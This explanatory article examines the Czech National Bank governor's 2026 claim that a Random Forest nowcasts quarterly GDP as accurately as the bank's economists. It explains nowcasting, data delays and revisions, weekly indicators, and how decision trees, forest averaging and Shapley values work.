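# The Czech National Bank's claim that AI forecasts GDP as well as economists

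## What the governor said in Kyoto, and what a nowcast is

The Czech National Bank, the country's central bank, estimates growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, before the official statistics come out. Since 2023 it has compared its economists' estimates with those of a machine-learning model, a program that derives its prediction rule from past data. In November 2026 the bank's governor, Aleš Michl, told an audience at Kyoto University that the two were about equally accurate. The model's estimates missed the official figure by 0.22 percentage points on average, and the economists' by 0.21. Each estimate covered the quarter then under way, not the year ahead.

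### The lecture

Michl gave a talk titled "AI forecasts GDP as well as economists" on 13 November 2026. The Czech National Bank's online list, *Governor's speeches and interviews*, describes its subject as how a central bank can use AI to read the economy in real time. On the same day, the bank posted an updated version of *How accurate are AI models at nowcasting GDP?*, a blog article by Michl, Jan Botka, Ondřej Michálek and Matěj Šarboch. The article covers the comparison in more detail.

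The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that central banks own, published the speech on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) summarised it a day later and wrongly attributed several of Michl's statements to the BIS. The BIS reprints speeches by central bankers from many countries, and reprinting a speech does not mean that it endorses the numbers.

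According to EconoTimes, Michl said the bank uses weekly data, such as electricity consumption and truck traffic, to estimate growth in the current quarter. It began adding machine learning to this work in 2023. In the comparison, the economists could use all the bank's models and their own judgement. The machine's estimate came from a single model, a Random Forest, which averages the results of 1,000 simple models, and nobody adjusted that estimate. Both sides had the same data and made their estimates on the same day. Michl also said the bank had run the comparison in practice since 2023, not only on historical data, which matters because people who build a model on historical data already know the outcomes.

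Michl said that for now "the judge remains human," but that this could change. He said the machine alone was already as good as the economists with all their models, and he predicted that it would soon be better.

The first half of that statement is a fair rounding of the two averages, which put the economists ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. The prediction has much less support. EconoTimes reports no date or margin for it, and averages over the whole period cannot show which side is gaining on the other. Supporting the prediction would require evidence that the AI's errors are shrinking faster from year to year than the economists'.

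Michl also said in the talk that AI helps the bank's staff write machine-learning code and retrain forecasting models. The bank runs AI on its own servers for sensitive information and uses cloud tools for other work, and it has a rule on which data may leave its systems. In 2025 it set up a laboratory to test AI, blockchain and digital currencies, and that November it bought a $1 million trial portfolio containing bitcoin, dollar stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the dollar) and a tokenised deposit. Michl summed up the approach as "conservative in monetary policy" and "innovative in everything else". He had spoken on similar themes at the University of Chicago in February 2026, in a lecture called *Buying Bitcoin, Building AI, Beating Inflation*, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April.

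This enthusiasm had met with a mixed reception at home even before Kyoto. In *Umělá inteligence v Česku po habsbursku. Nejdřív razítko, pak možná server*, a column in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, Kocman (2026) recounted how Michl had shown off on X a graphics card he had fitted himself, the eighth in one of the bank's servers. The photographs from the data centre drew both admiration and mockery.

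### Michl and the Czech National Bank

Michl is an economist with a doctorate in finance from the University of Economics in Prague, according to *Aleš Michl*, his speaker biography for the Singapore FinTech Festival. He sat on the bank's board before he became governor in July 2022. *Benefiting From A New Philosophy* (Keay, 2025) gives his term as six years.

In *Imagine a world where algorithms and technology assist us*, Michl (2025) describes the bank's mandate as low inflation and financial stability. Inflation was 17.5% when he took over in July 2022 and peaked at 18% two months later. By February 2024 it had fallen to the bank's 2% target, as Michl (2026) said in *Forever hawkish*, a speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The bank's main instrument is the two-week repo rate, the interest it pays commercial banks on money they deposit with it for two weeks. TVP World reported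 that the bank raised this rate to 3.75% in June 2026, its first increase in four years.

A central bank that sets interest rates needs to know how strongly the economy is currently growing, because a strong economy tends to push prices up and a weak one tends to hold them down. *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world*, a European Central Bank article (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025), gives this as the reason central banks keep building and refining models for short-term GDP estimates. The Czech model is one of many, and most of the others predate the current interest in AI.

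Michl was presenting his own project in Kyoto, which is a reason to look closely at how the bank ran the test. He co-wrote the article that sets out the comparison, and he has pressed for an overhaul of the bank's models since at least August 2023, when he wrote that they should be audited and critically assessed. The bank published the results of its first external review of monetary policy in November 2024.

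### GDP growth, and why the official figure comes late

GDP is the value of all the goods and services that a country produces in a given period, leaving out those that other producers use up along the way, so that the flour in a loaf of bread does not count twice. GDP growth is the percentage change in that total, after statisticians have removed the effect of rising prices and of the seasons. If *Y* stands for output in one quarter and *Y₋₁* for output in the quarter before, then

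growth = 100 × (*Y* / *Y₋₁* − 1).

Suppose output rises from 2,000 billion korunas to 2,010 billion, which is growth of 0.5%. An economist who had estimated 0.3% was wrong by 0.2 percentage points (the unit for a difference between two percentages), or 4 billion korunas. The average errors the governor cited in Kyoto are about this size. Each is the mean of such differences, ignoring whether the estimates were too high or too low.

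These errors are easy to compare wrongly with those of foreign models, because countries express growth in different ways. American statisticians usually publish an annualised rate, which is the growth that would result if the economy kept up the quarter's pace for a year. The study *Nowcasting Real GDP Growth in The Bahamas* also uses annualised growth. On that scale, quarterly growth of 0.5% becomes about 2.0% and 0.3% becomes about 1.2%, so an error of 0.2 points becomes 0.8. The Czech model's 0.22 would become roughly 0.9. Comparing it with an American model's error without converting would make the Czech bank look far more accurate than it is.

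The official figure takes time because the statistical office has to wait for the quarter to end and then for data from firms, government bodies and customs records. It must add these up, remove the effects of price changes and seasonal patterns, and reconcile what the country produced with what people, firms and the state spent. *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time*, an older paper on the same problem, describes "considerable publication delays" and the sizeable uncertainty they leave about the present state of the economy.

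Older papers on the Czech economy put the delay at about 70 days. The Czech Statistical Office has since become quicker, and in recent years it has published a preliminary estimate about 30 days after the quarter ends and a fuller one after about 60. It revises both later as more complete returns come in.

Even the faster timetable leaves a long gap. Michl spoke in Kyoto six weeks into the fourth quarter of 2026. If the office keeps to its usual schedule, it will publish the first official figure for that quarter around the end of January 2027, about eleven weeks after the lecture. Until then, the newest official figure covers July to September. If the bank relied on GDP statistics alone, its view of the economy would be four months out of date by late January. With a 70-day delay, it would be more than five months out of date before the new figure arrived.

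### A nowcast is not a forecast for next year

Economists fill this gap with a nowcast, an estimate of growth for a quarter that is under way or has just ended, made before the official figure exists. In an article about inflation, the bank similarly defines nowcasting as estimating current figures that nobody has published yet. Real World Data Science's *Nowcasting upgrade for better real time estimation of GDP and inflation* explains that the principle is to use whatever information comes out early. The best-known example is GDPNow, a running estimate of American growth that the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta updates six or seven times a month as new data arrive.

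A forecast, in the strict sense, concerns a period that has not begun. By the middle of a quarter, factories have used electricity and trucks have driven on the motorways, and some of this activity already appears in the data. The quarter's growth rate is already partly settled, and a nowcast estimates it from this incomplete evidence. No such data exist for next year. Next year's growth depends on future interest rates, foreign demand, energy prices and government budgets, and a forecaster has to make assumptions about all of them. The difference is like that between projecting an election result from the districts that have reported and guessing it a year before the vote.

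In everyday use, people often don't distinguish nowcasts from forecasts, partly because a single published number can contain both. In the Czech National Bank's *Governor’s notes for a fireside chat with Goldman Sachs in London* (June 2026), Michl wrote that he expected the bank's updated forecast to lower its estimate of growth for that year. At that point the first quarter already had an official figure, the second was nearly over and needed a nowcast, and only the third and fourth required a forecast in the strict sense.

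The nowcast is also the starting point for the longer forecast. *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time* describes how policymakers feed their estimates of the present into the core models that look further ahead. If the nowcast is wrong, the longer forecast starts from the wrong point. But an accurate nowcast does not guarantee that the rest of the forecast is right, because other models and assumptions produce it.

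The lecture's title uses "forecasts" loosely to mean nowcasts, and the title of the companion blog article is more exact. A listener who knew only the lecture's title could easily have concluded that a machine now predicts next year's growth as well as the bank's staff. The Kyoto figures do not show whether that is true. A model could be excellent at estimating the current quarter from electricity and truck data but useless for the year after, for which those data do not yet exist.

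### What "AI" means here

The word "AI" can also mislead. To most people in 2026 it suggests a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which uses a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of text. The model in the Czech comparison is a Random Forest, which takes in a row of numbers, such as last month's electricity use, and returns one number, its estimate of GDP growth. It cannot read text or answer questions, and it has no information about what the numbers represent. The method dates from 2001, two decades before ChatGPT.

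The GDP model can be called AI, as the bank uses the term for more than language models. *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, a February 2025 blog post by Michl, Tomáš Adam and Josef Švéda, lists large language models and machine-learning models as separate kinds of AI. To forecast medium-term inflation, they asked two language models, OpenAI's o1 and Grok 2, what inflation would be, which cannot be done with the GDP model.

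The Kyoto result does not show whether a chatbot could match the bank's economists. The rapid improvement of AI in general is also weak support for Michl's prediction that the machine will soon pull ahead, because most of that improvement has come in language models, and a better chatbot does not make a Random Forest more accurate. Better language models could help indirectly. If AI helps the staff write code and retrain models, as Michl says it does, they can try more versions and more data in the same time, and some of those may work better.

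The photographs of the server can also mislead, because forecasting GDP doesn't require such hardware. An organisation needs graphics cards like those Michl installed to run large language models on its own premises. A GDP model needs far less computing power, since three decades of quarterly statistics fill only 120 rows of a table. Even with several hundred columns of indicators, an ordinary laptop can grow 1,000 decision trees on a table that size in seconds or minutes.

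## The data that arrive before GDP

Indicators are data series that come out before GDP and tend to move with it. None of them covers the whole economy. Industrial output leaves out hairdressers and hospitals, for example, and retail sales leave out exports. Forecasters therefore have to combine many indicators to make a nowcast, and much of the difficulty is that the data come out on different days.

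### What comes out when

Marek Rusnák's 2013 paper for the bank, *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time*, lists 28 series with their usual publication delays between 2005 and 2012. GDP now comes out sooner than it did then, but the few newer release dates available for the monthly series show delays close to those in the paper.

Financial data, such as exchange rates, interest rates, share prices and the oil price, are available immediately. But they mostly reflect what investors expect, and investors are often wrong about growth.

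In Rusnák's table, surveys of firms and consumers come out two to seven days before the end of the month they cover. They still come out before the month ends. The Czech Statistical Office's *Overall confidence in the economy increased slightly* (2026), on the February survey, is dated 24 February. The weakness of surveys is that they typically ask whether business will get better or worse, not by how much.

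Unemployment and consumer prices come out 8 to 11 days after the month ends, and money and credit after about 30. The series closest to GDP take the longest. Exports and imports took 35 to 39 days, industrial and construction output 37 to 45, and retail sales 35 to 49. *The Rushin Index* (Adam, Michálek and colleagues, 2021) still reported a delay of about six weeks for industry and retail.

Rusnák also included six foreign series, among them German exports (40 days) and the Ifo index, a survey of German firms that appears four to ten days before the month's end. The foreign series mattered most. When he removed them from his model, its errors grew at every stage of the quarter, whereas removing the surveys made little difference except early on, when few other data were available. Czech exports and imports together came to about 146% of GDP in 2011, so it is not surprising that German data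 help forecast Czech GDP.

Rusnák's list has no weekly series. In neighbouring Slovakia, electricity consumption data are available after one day, and each week's road-toll data come out the following Monday, according to Lörinc's *Short-Term Forecasting of Slovak GDP Based on High-Frequency Data* (2025).

### One quarter on two dates

The table shows which data an economist would have had for the second quarter of 2026 (April to June) on 15 May and on 1 July, assuming Rusnák's delays for the monthly series and the Slovak delays for the weekly series.

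| Series | Usual delay | Available on 15 May | Available on 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | 1 day | 1 April to 14 May | whole quarter |
| Road tolls | until the next Monday | 1 April to 10 May | 1 April to 28 June |
| Share prices, interest and exchange rates | none | 1 April to 15 May | whole quarter |
| Business and consumer surveys | 2 to 7 days before the month's end | April | April, May, June |
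| Unemployment, consumer prices | 8 to 11 days | April | April, May |
| Money and credit | 30 to 31 days | nothing | April, May |
| Exports and imports | 35 to 39 days | nothing | April |
| Industrial and construction output | 37 to 45 days | nothing | April |
| Retail sales | 35 to 49 days | nothing | April |

In mid-May, halfway through the second quarter, the economist had no figures for that quarter's factory output or retail sales. The latest figures were for March. The economist did have the preliminary estimate of first-quarter GDP, which is currently published around the end of April.

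By 1 July the quarter was over, but industrial output figures were available for only one of its three months. The first official GDP estimate was due around 30 July, and the June output figure between 6 and 14 August. On this timetable, a nowcaster never sees a full quarter of industrial output before GDP comes out.

The accuracy of a nowcast therefore depends heavily on its date. If the Czech economists had made their estimates six weeks after the machine, they would have had a large advantage. Requiring both sides to estimate on the same day removes that advantage.

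### Fitting the series together

GDP growth is one number per quarter, but industrial output has three monthly figures for the same quarter and electricity has about 13 weekly ones. Most standard methods need one value of each series for each period.

The simplest approach is to average the faster series over each quarter. An economist can calculate how average electricity consumption changed from one 13-week quarter to the next and compare that change with GDP growth. But this loses the timing within the quarter. A slump in the last two weeks lowers the average as much as an equal slump in the first two, even though the later one is a worse sign for the next quarter.

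The alternative is to treat GDP as a monthly or weekly series with most of its values missing, and to estimate those values with a statistical model. Rusnák did this by month, using a dynamic factor model, which explains many indicators by a few common movements. Lörinc did it by week, which is awkward because months do not divide into whole weeks and a quarter in his data can have 12, 13 or 14 weeks.

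The data series also end at different dates, which economists call the ragged end. On 1 July the electricity series ran to June, consumer prices to May and industrial output to April. Cutting every series off in April would make the table tidy, but it would discard the newest information, and the reason for making a nowcast is to use that information.

Forecasters fill these gaps with estimates, which go into the nowcast alongside the published figures. They can extend each series from its own past values, as Adam and colleagues did with monthly indicators in one of their tests. They can also use a Kalman filter, a procedure that estimates the missing values and corrects them each time a new figure comes in. In a model that links the series, strong surveys and heavy electricity use in May would raise the estimate of May's industrial output.

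### Revisions, and why a fair test needs old data

Statisticians also revise the published figures, both to include late returns and because they recalculate the seasonal pattern as each new month's data arrive. This recalculation changes the figures for earlier months even when no firm has corrected anything. Ten of Rusnák's 28 series are revised often, including industrial output, retail sales, trade and GDP itself, while most surveys and market prices are not revised.

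Revisions can change whether the economy appears to have shrunk. The preliminary estimate for the third quarter of 2011 showed that the Czech economy had stalled, but the fuller release a few weeks later showed that it had shrunk. Between 2005 and 2012 the bank published 32 comments on new GDP figures, and in roughly 17 it named revisions to the national accounts as one reason its own estimate had been wrong.

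This makes it easy to run an unfair test by accident. Suppose someone in 2026 tests how well a model would have estimated growth in the second quarter of 2023 by downloading the current data and running the model on it. That file has no ragged end in mid-2023, and its figure for industrial output in April 2023 includes corrections that the office made months or years later. The economists who estimated that quarter at the time had only the first version. If the model beats them, it may be only because it had better data.

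The remedy is to use data vintages, the data as they stood on a given day. Rusnák assembled 99 of them, one for each month from October 2004 to December 2012. He took many from the OECD's archive of vintages and others from old bulletins and press releases. He also redid the seasonal adjustment for each date, because adjusting the whole series once would have let later trends affect earlier estimates.

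Many researchers use a less strict method, the pseudo-real-time test, which leaves out figures that had not yet been published on a given day but keeps the revised versions of the rest. Adam and colleagues used this method, as did Lörinc. It accounts for the missing figures but not for revisions, so it tends to make a model look better than it would have been at the time.

Nobody needs to reconstruct the data available at the time if both forecasts are recorded as they are made. If the Czech comparison ran live, as Michl says, the economists and the Random Forest both used the figures available then.

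### Whether weekly data help

The bank had already worked with the weekly series that Michl mentioned in Kyoto, electricity consumption and truck traffic. During the pandemic, when the usual indicators came too late to show how far the economy had fallen, Michl and three colleagues built a weekly index of Czech economic activity. They called it the Rushin, after Alois Rašín, Czechoslovakia's first finance minister, and the English word "rush". Michl and one of those colleagues, Ondřej Michálek, later co-wrote the bank's article on the GDP comparison.

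The index combines four weekly series with six monthly ones. The weekly series are electricity consumption, truck mileage on German toll roads, the Prague share index and Google searches for the Czech word for unemployment benefit. The monthly ones are manufacturing output, retail sales, sales of services, truck tolls on two Czech motorways, the Ifo index and a leading indicator from the OECD. Adam, Michálek and Slezáková (2021) explain in *The Rushin economic activity index* that electricity use stands in for manufacturing, the searches for the labour market and truck traffic for trade.

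Raw electricity data reflect the weather more than the economy. Adam and colleagues kept only the hours from 8 am to 6 pm on working days and estimated how the load varies with temperature and holidays. The average load was about 10,700 megawatts at zero degrees. It was about 1,300 megawatts lower when the temperature was ten degrees higher, and about 2,000 lower on public holidays. They subtracted these effects and a remaining seasonal pattern before using the series.

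For each weekly series they then calculated

growth = 100 × (average of the last 13 weeks / average of the 13 weeks before − 1),

and did the same for the monthly series with blocks of three months. The index is a weighted average of the ten growth rates. The weights come from principal component analysis, which gives more weight to series that move closely with the rest. Finally, they rescaled the result so that its average and its swings match those of GDP growth. GDP does not otherwise enter the calculation, although they chose the ten series partly for their correlation with it.

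The weekly index uses thirteen-week averages, so it reacts to changes in the economy with a delay. At the end of a quarter's first month, the latest average covers about four weeks of the new quarter and nine of the old one. Its value then explained only about 40% of the variation in GDP growth, which Adam and colleagues considered too little for a nowcast. Adding the value from the end of the second month raised this to 83%.

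They also compared nowcasts from the Rushin with those from 15 simpler equations that used ordinary monthly indicators. They measured accuracy by root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight than the average error does. The weekly data brought no clear gain in the calm years from 2016 to 2019, when the Rushin's end-of-quarter estimates had an error of 0.69 percentage points and the alternatives ranged from 0.65 to 0.98.

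The electricity and truck data helped during the pandemic, when the Rushin's error at the end of the quarter was 1.6 points, the lowest of all. At the end of a quarter's first month, its error was 3.71 points and six of the 15 alternatives did better, the best with an error of 2.87. Adam and colleagues called such differences negligible, but early estimates matter because the index was built mainly for speed. The bank's comparison of economists and AI began after the pandemic, so on this evidence the electricity and truck data may have contributed rather little to the 0.22.

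The Czech National Bank still publishes the index monthly. On 8 June 2026 it showed quarterly growth of 0.5%, according to the bank's *The Rushin*, which describes the index as one of the indicators the bank's analysts rely on, not an official nowcast.

Lörinc's Slovak results are less favourable to weekly data. He built one model from 17 monthly and quarterly series, and another that also included ten weekly ones, such as flights, petrol prices, road tolls and sales through electronic cash registers. Every week he had each model estimate year-on-year growth, for 17 quarters from early 2020 to early 2024. Without the weekly series the average error was 2.21 percentage points. With them it rose to 2.79, which was worse than the 2.63 of a naive rule that projects growth from its own previous value. (These errors are not comparable with the Czech 0.22, since they concern growth over a whole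 year and include the pandemic.)

The model with weekly data did fairly well in calm periods but missed both the slump of 2020 and the rebound of 2021, the opposite of what the Rushin's makers found. One likely reason is that several of the Slovak series were very short. The flight data began in 2019 and the cash-register data in February 2020, so there was almost no earlier data for estimating how a fall in either related to GDP. Lörinc also took his estimates directly from a weekly activity index, and he notes that this method was not designed to give the most accurate GDP figure.

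He then averaged the weekly series to months and kept only the five that correlated best with GDP. The error fell to 2.00, the lowest of any version he tried. That suggests that the weekly data held useful information that noise had obscured. But the improvement comes partly from hindsight, because the cash-register series began in February 2020 and its correlation with GDP can only have been calculated from the same quarters that the model then had to estimate. Each model's 224 weekly estimates also cover only 17 growth figures, which is not much evidence for choosing between 2.00 and 2.21.

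Electricity consumption was among the series Lörinc dropped, because its correlation with Slovak GDP was −0.18. The corresponding figure in the Czech index was 0.77. The two studies cover different years and measure growth differently, but how the data were prepared probably explains part of the gap. Lörinc compared each week's consumption with the same week a year earlier, which removes normal seasonal variation but not the effect of an unusually mild winter.

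## How a Random Forest turns indicators into one GDP figure

A Random Forest starts from a table with one row for each past quarter. The columns hold that quarter's indicators, such as growth in electricity consumption or in German exports, and a last column holds the GDP growth that the statistical office later published. A program uses this table to build many decision trees, each of which sorts the quarters into groups using yes-or-no questions about the indicators. To estimate growth in the current quarter, the program runs that quarter's indicators through every tree and averages the results. The Czech National Bank uses 1,000 trees.

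The table has to match the data available on the day of the nowcast. On 1 July 2026, for example, a forest built on full-quarter averages would have lacked industrial output for May and June. Forecasters can avoid filling such gaps with estimates by giving each month its own column and using only the columns that are normally full by that point in a quarter.

Forty monthly indicators make 240 columns if each month of the current and previous quarters has its own column. This may be why EconoTimes mentions "dozens of indicators" in one place and "hundreds of data series" in another.

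### One decision tree

Suppose the table has only four past quarters and one indicator, electricity consumption.

| Quarter | Electricity growth | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| A | −2% | −0.4% |
| B | −1% | 0.0% |
| C | 1% | 0.4% |
| D | 2% | 0.8% |

A tree with no questions gives the same estimate for every quarter, the average of the four growth figures, which is 0.2%. To measure how badly this fits, the program squares the four differences and adds them up:

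(−0.6)² + (−0.2)² + 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.80.

It then looks for the question that lowers this sum the most. Asking whether electricity growth was above zero puts A and B in one group, with average GDP growth of −0.2%, and C and D in another, with 0.6%. Every quarter is now 0.2 points from its group's average, so the sum falls to 4 × 0.2² = 0.16. Splitting at −1.5% or 1.5% would leave a sum of 0.32, so the program splits at zero. The finished tree estimates GDP growth at 0.6% if electricity consumption grew and −0.2% if it did not.

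In general, the program chooses the indicator and the threshold that make

Σ (*y* − average of left group)² + Σ (*y* − average of right group)²

as small as possible, where *y* is GDP growth and each sum runs over the quarters in that group. With 120 quarters and 50 indicators there are up to 119 thresholds for each indicator, or 5,950 possible splits, and a computer can try them all in a fraction of a second.

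The program then repeats the search inside each group and may pick a different indicator in each. Trees appeal to economists mainly because this lets them find patterns that depend on several indicators without anyone specifying those patterns beforehand. For example, a weak business survey may signal a recession when exports are also falling but mean little when exports are growing. In an ordinary linear regression, a one-point change in the survey has the same effect in every quarter unless the economist adds a term that lets the effect vary.

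It is hard to know when to stop splitting. In the example, two more splits would put each quarter in its own group and reduce the squared error to zero. The tree would then estimate GDP growth at 0.8% whenever electricity growth exceeded 1.5%, because GDP grew 0.8% in quarter D. But part of that growth may have had nothing to do with electricity, perhaps because a tax change led people to buy cars early. The tree would fit the past quarters perfectly, but its next estimate could include the effect of a one-off event like this.

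Single trees are also unstable. The program never revisits an earlier split, so if a revision to one quarter's data changes the first split, all the later ones can change too.

### A thousand trees on random parts of the data

A Random Forest reduces this instability by growing many trees on slightly different data and averaging their results. For each tree, the program draws quarters from the table at random until it has as many as the table holds. It can draw the same quarter more than once, so some quarters repeat and others are left out. The American statistician Leo Breiman proposed averaging trees grown this way in 1996, five years before he published the Random Forest.

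Here are three possible draws from the four quarters above, with the split that leaves the smallest squared error in each. The last column shows each tree's estimate for a new quarter in which electricity consumption fell by 0.3%.

| Quarters drawn | Split at | Estimate below the split | Estimate above the split | Estimate for −0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0% | −0.2% | 0.6% | −0.2% |
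| A, C, D, D | −0.5% | −0.4% | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| A, A, B, C | −1.5% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The three estimates average about 0.2%. The first tree alone jumps from −0.2% to 0.6% as electricity growth crosses zero, which is implausible. The trees change their estimates at different points, so the average rises in smaller steps. With 1,000 trees and many indicators, the steps are even smaller.

In a table of 120 quarters, a random draw of this kind includes about 76 different quarters and leaves out the other 44. The program can therefore test the forest by estimating each quarter using only the trees that left it out. For GDP, this test overstates the forest's accuracy, because a tree that leaves out the second quarter of 2015 may still include the quarters just after it, which nobody had at the time. A stricter test builds the forest using only quarters before the one it has to estimate.

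Breiman's 2001 version added a second kind of randomness. At each split, the program can use only a random subset of the indicators, often a third of them. Suppose the table also has a business survey, with scores of −5, 4, 6 and 1 for quarters A to D. The best split on the survey separates A from the rest and leaves a squared error of 0.32, twice that of the electricity split. If both indicators were always available, nearly every tree would begin with electricity. When the random subset leaves electricity out, the tree begins with the survey and gives −0.4% or 0.4%.

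It may seem odd to withhold the best indicator on purpose. This makes the individual tree worse, but it can make the average better.

### Why the trees must differ

Averaging removes errors only if the trees make different ones. Let σ² be the variance of a single tree's estimate, which measures how far the estimate would scatter if the past data and the random draws had come out differently. Let ρ be the correlation between the estimates of two trees. The sum of *B* trees contains *B* variances of σ² and *B*(*B* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *B*² gives the variance of the average:

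[*B*σ² + *B*(*B* − 1)ρσ²] / *B*² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*B*.

The second term shrinks as the number of trees grows, but the first doesn't depend on *B* at all. Suppose that a single tree's estimate has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of σ = 0.6 percentage points and that ρ = 0.25. With 1,000 trees the variance is

0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.36/1,000 = 0.09027,

and the standard deviation falls from 0.60 to about 0.30. These values are illustrative, as are the other correlations in the table, which gives the standard deviation of the average in percentage points.

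| Number of trees | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

Averaging would remove almost all of the scatter if the trees were completely unrelated (ρ = 0) and none of it if they were identical (ρ = 1). Real forests lie in between because every tree draws on the same few decades of data. Random subsets of indicators lower ρ, but they also make the individual trees less accurate, and the best subset size depends on the data. If one indicator is far more informative than the rest, a small subset will often exclude it, and the loss of accuracy in the individual trees may outweigh the benefit of averaging.

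Going from 100 trees to 1,000 hardly changes the standard deviation when ρ is 0.25, but it makes the result more repeatable. Two forests built from the same data with different random draws will give slightly different estimates, and the second term of the formula measures this scatter. In the example, the scatter is about 0.05 percentage points with 100 trees and 0.016 with 1,000.

The formula covers only scatter. If every tree puts growth 0.1 points too low, so does their average, however many there are.

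According to EconoTimes, Michl said the combined result was more accurate than any single model, but averaging does not guarantee that. Suppose growth turned out to be 0.1% in the quarter when electricity consumption fell 0.3%. The average of the three trees would be off by 0.12 percentage points. Two of the trees would be off by more, 0.30 and 0.57, but the third would be off by only 0.10. The squared error of the average is only guaranteed to be no larger than the average of the trees' squared errors. Over a small number of quarters, a few of 1,000 trees could easily be more accurate than the forest by luck. Nobody could have identified those trees beforehand, so the average is still the sensible choice.

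In *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods*, Kant, Pick and de Winter (2024) found that, on average, a Random Forest gave the most accurate nowcasts of Dutch GDP growth.

### Growth outside the range of past data

In the example, the tree's estimate is 0.6% whether electricity growth is 2%, 5% or 50%. The tree puts all growth above zero in one group, and the estimate for that group is the average of two past quarters.

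This holds for any forest of this kind. Each tree's estimate is an average of past growth figures, and the forest's estimate is an average of those averages, so

estimate = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ,

where the *y*s are the growth figures of past quarters and the weights *w* are never negative and add up to one. Such a sum cannot be higher than the highest past figure or lower than the lowest. A linear regression has no such limit. Fitted to the same four quarters, it gives 0.2 + 0.28 × electricity growth, or 1.6% when electricity grows by 5%. That could be badly wrong too, since the four quarters contain no evidence about growth that fast. But it at least moves in the right direction.

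In the spring of 2020 Czech output fell more than twice as much as in the worst quarter of the 2009 recession. A Random Forest built on data up to 2019 could not have predicted a fall much larger than the one in 2009, whatever the values of its indicators. The forest also gives no clear warning when conditions are unfamiliar, because its trees do not necessarily disagree more. For electricity growth of 5%, the three trees above give 0.6%, 0.67% and 0.2%, the same as for 2%. A forecaster has to check separately whether any indicator is outside its past range.

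Once the training data include the pandemic quarters, the forest can estimate large falls, but it still understates them. Suppose output fell by 9% in the worst quarter on record and by 3% in the next worst. About 37% of the trees are built without the worst quarter, so their estimates cannot go below −3%. Even if every indicator exactly repeated its values from the worst quarter, the forest's estimate would be no lower than about −6.8%.

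The extreme quarters can also distort estimates for ordinary ones. Forecasters often require each group to hold at least five quarters, to keep the trees from fitting chance patterns. If a group contains four quarters with growth of 0.4% and one with a 9% fall in output, its average is about −1.5%, and the tree will give that figure for any later quarter that falls into the group. Leaving the pandemic out of the table avoids this distortion, but then the forest has no data on a collapse.

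An energy crisis can push prices up faster than ever before. If the price of gas had never risen by more than 50% in a quarter, the program would put a rise of 60% and a rise of 300% in the same group, because it has no past quarters with which to tell them apart. The usual relationships between the indicators and GDP can also change while every figure stays within its normal range. When electricity becomes very expensive, households and firms use less of it, so consumption can fall even if output doesn't. The example tree would still give −0.2%. A regression would make the same mistake, because any method that relies on past patterns has this weakness.

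The simplest remedy for the limit on range is to give the model growth rates instead of levels. Prices and output tend to rise over the decades, so their levels soon exceed past values, while growth rates mostly stay within their past range. The model in the Czech comparison estimates a growth rate, so the problem arises only when growth is exceptionally high or low.

A forecaster can also make a first estimate with a regression and then use a forest to estimate the regression's errors. In the example, the regression's errors on the four past quarters are all under 0.1 points, so a forest could change the 1.6% estimate only slightly. Some variants instead fit a small regression inside each group rather than taking the average. Both methods can give estimates higher or lower than any past figure, but they bring back the risk that a line fitted to normal quarters will give an absurd figure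 in an unusual one.

The last remedy is for an economist to overrule the model. In the spring of 2020, anyone could see that shops and factories were closed, but the table of past quarters contained nothing comparable. In the bank's comparison, nobody adjusted the Random Forest's estimate.

### Which indicators moved the estimate

A person can follow one small tree by hand but not 1,000 large ones, so an economist who gets an estimate of 0.7% from a forest cannot simply look up why it isn't 0.2%. Economists often explain such estimates with Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician who worked out in 1953 how to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Applied to a forest, his method divides the gap between the model's estimate and its usual estimate among the indicators.

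Suppose a forest uses two indicators, electricity and a business survey. Its best estimate of GDP growth is the average of 0.2% with neither indicator, 0.5% with electricity alone, 0.3% with the survey alone, and 0.7% with both. Electricity adds 0.3 points if it is added first (0.5 − 0.2) and 0.4 if it is added after the survey (0.7 − 0.3). Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.35. The survey adds 0.1 or 0.2, which averages 0.15. Together, the two Shapley values account for the 0.5-point gap between the average and the estimate with both indicators.

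With more indicators the calculation runs through every order in which one could add them. The Shapley value of indicator *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *p* is the number of indicators, *S* runs over every group of indicators that leaves out *j*, |*S*| is the size of that group, and *v* is the estimate that uses only the indicators in brackets. A common way to leave an indicator out is to put in its values from many past quarters, one at a time, and average the resulting estimates.

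The number of groups doubles with each new indicator, and for 60 indicators it exceeds a billion billion. Programs therefore sample the possible orders at random. For decision trees, they can also use a shortcut that avoids listing the groups, because each tree uses only a limited number of splits.

Central banks already use Shapley values. In *Deep-π*, a European Central Bank working paper, Montes-Galdón (2026) applied them to a neural network (another machine-learning method) that estimates the persistent part of American inflation from 122 monthly indicators. Employment figures contributed most to the rise in that estimate after the pandemic. At the Czech National Bank, Blaha (2026) used Shapley values to interpret a separate random forest that forecasts inflation.

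For a nowcast, the values could show that strong electricity consumption added 0.35 points to the average quarter's estimate and that weak German exports subtracted 0.1. An economist could then check whether the electricity figure reflected busy factories or a cold spell. This would be useful to the bank, since its governor would presumably want to be able to explain any estimate used to defend an interest-rate decision.

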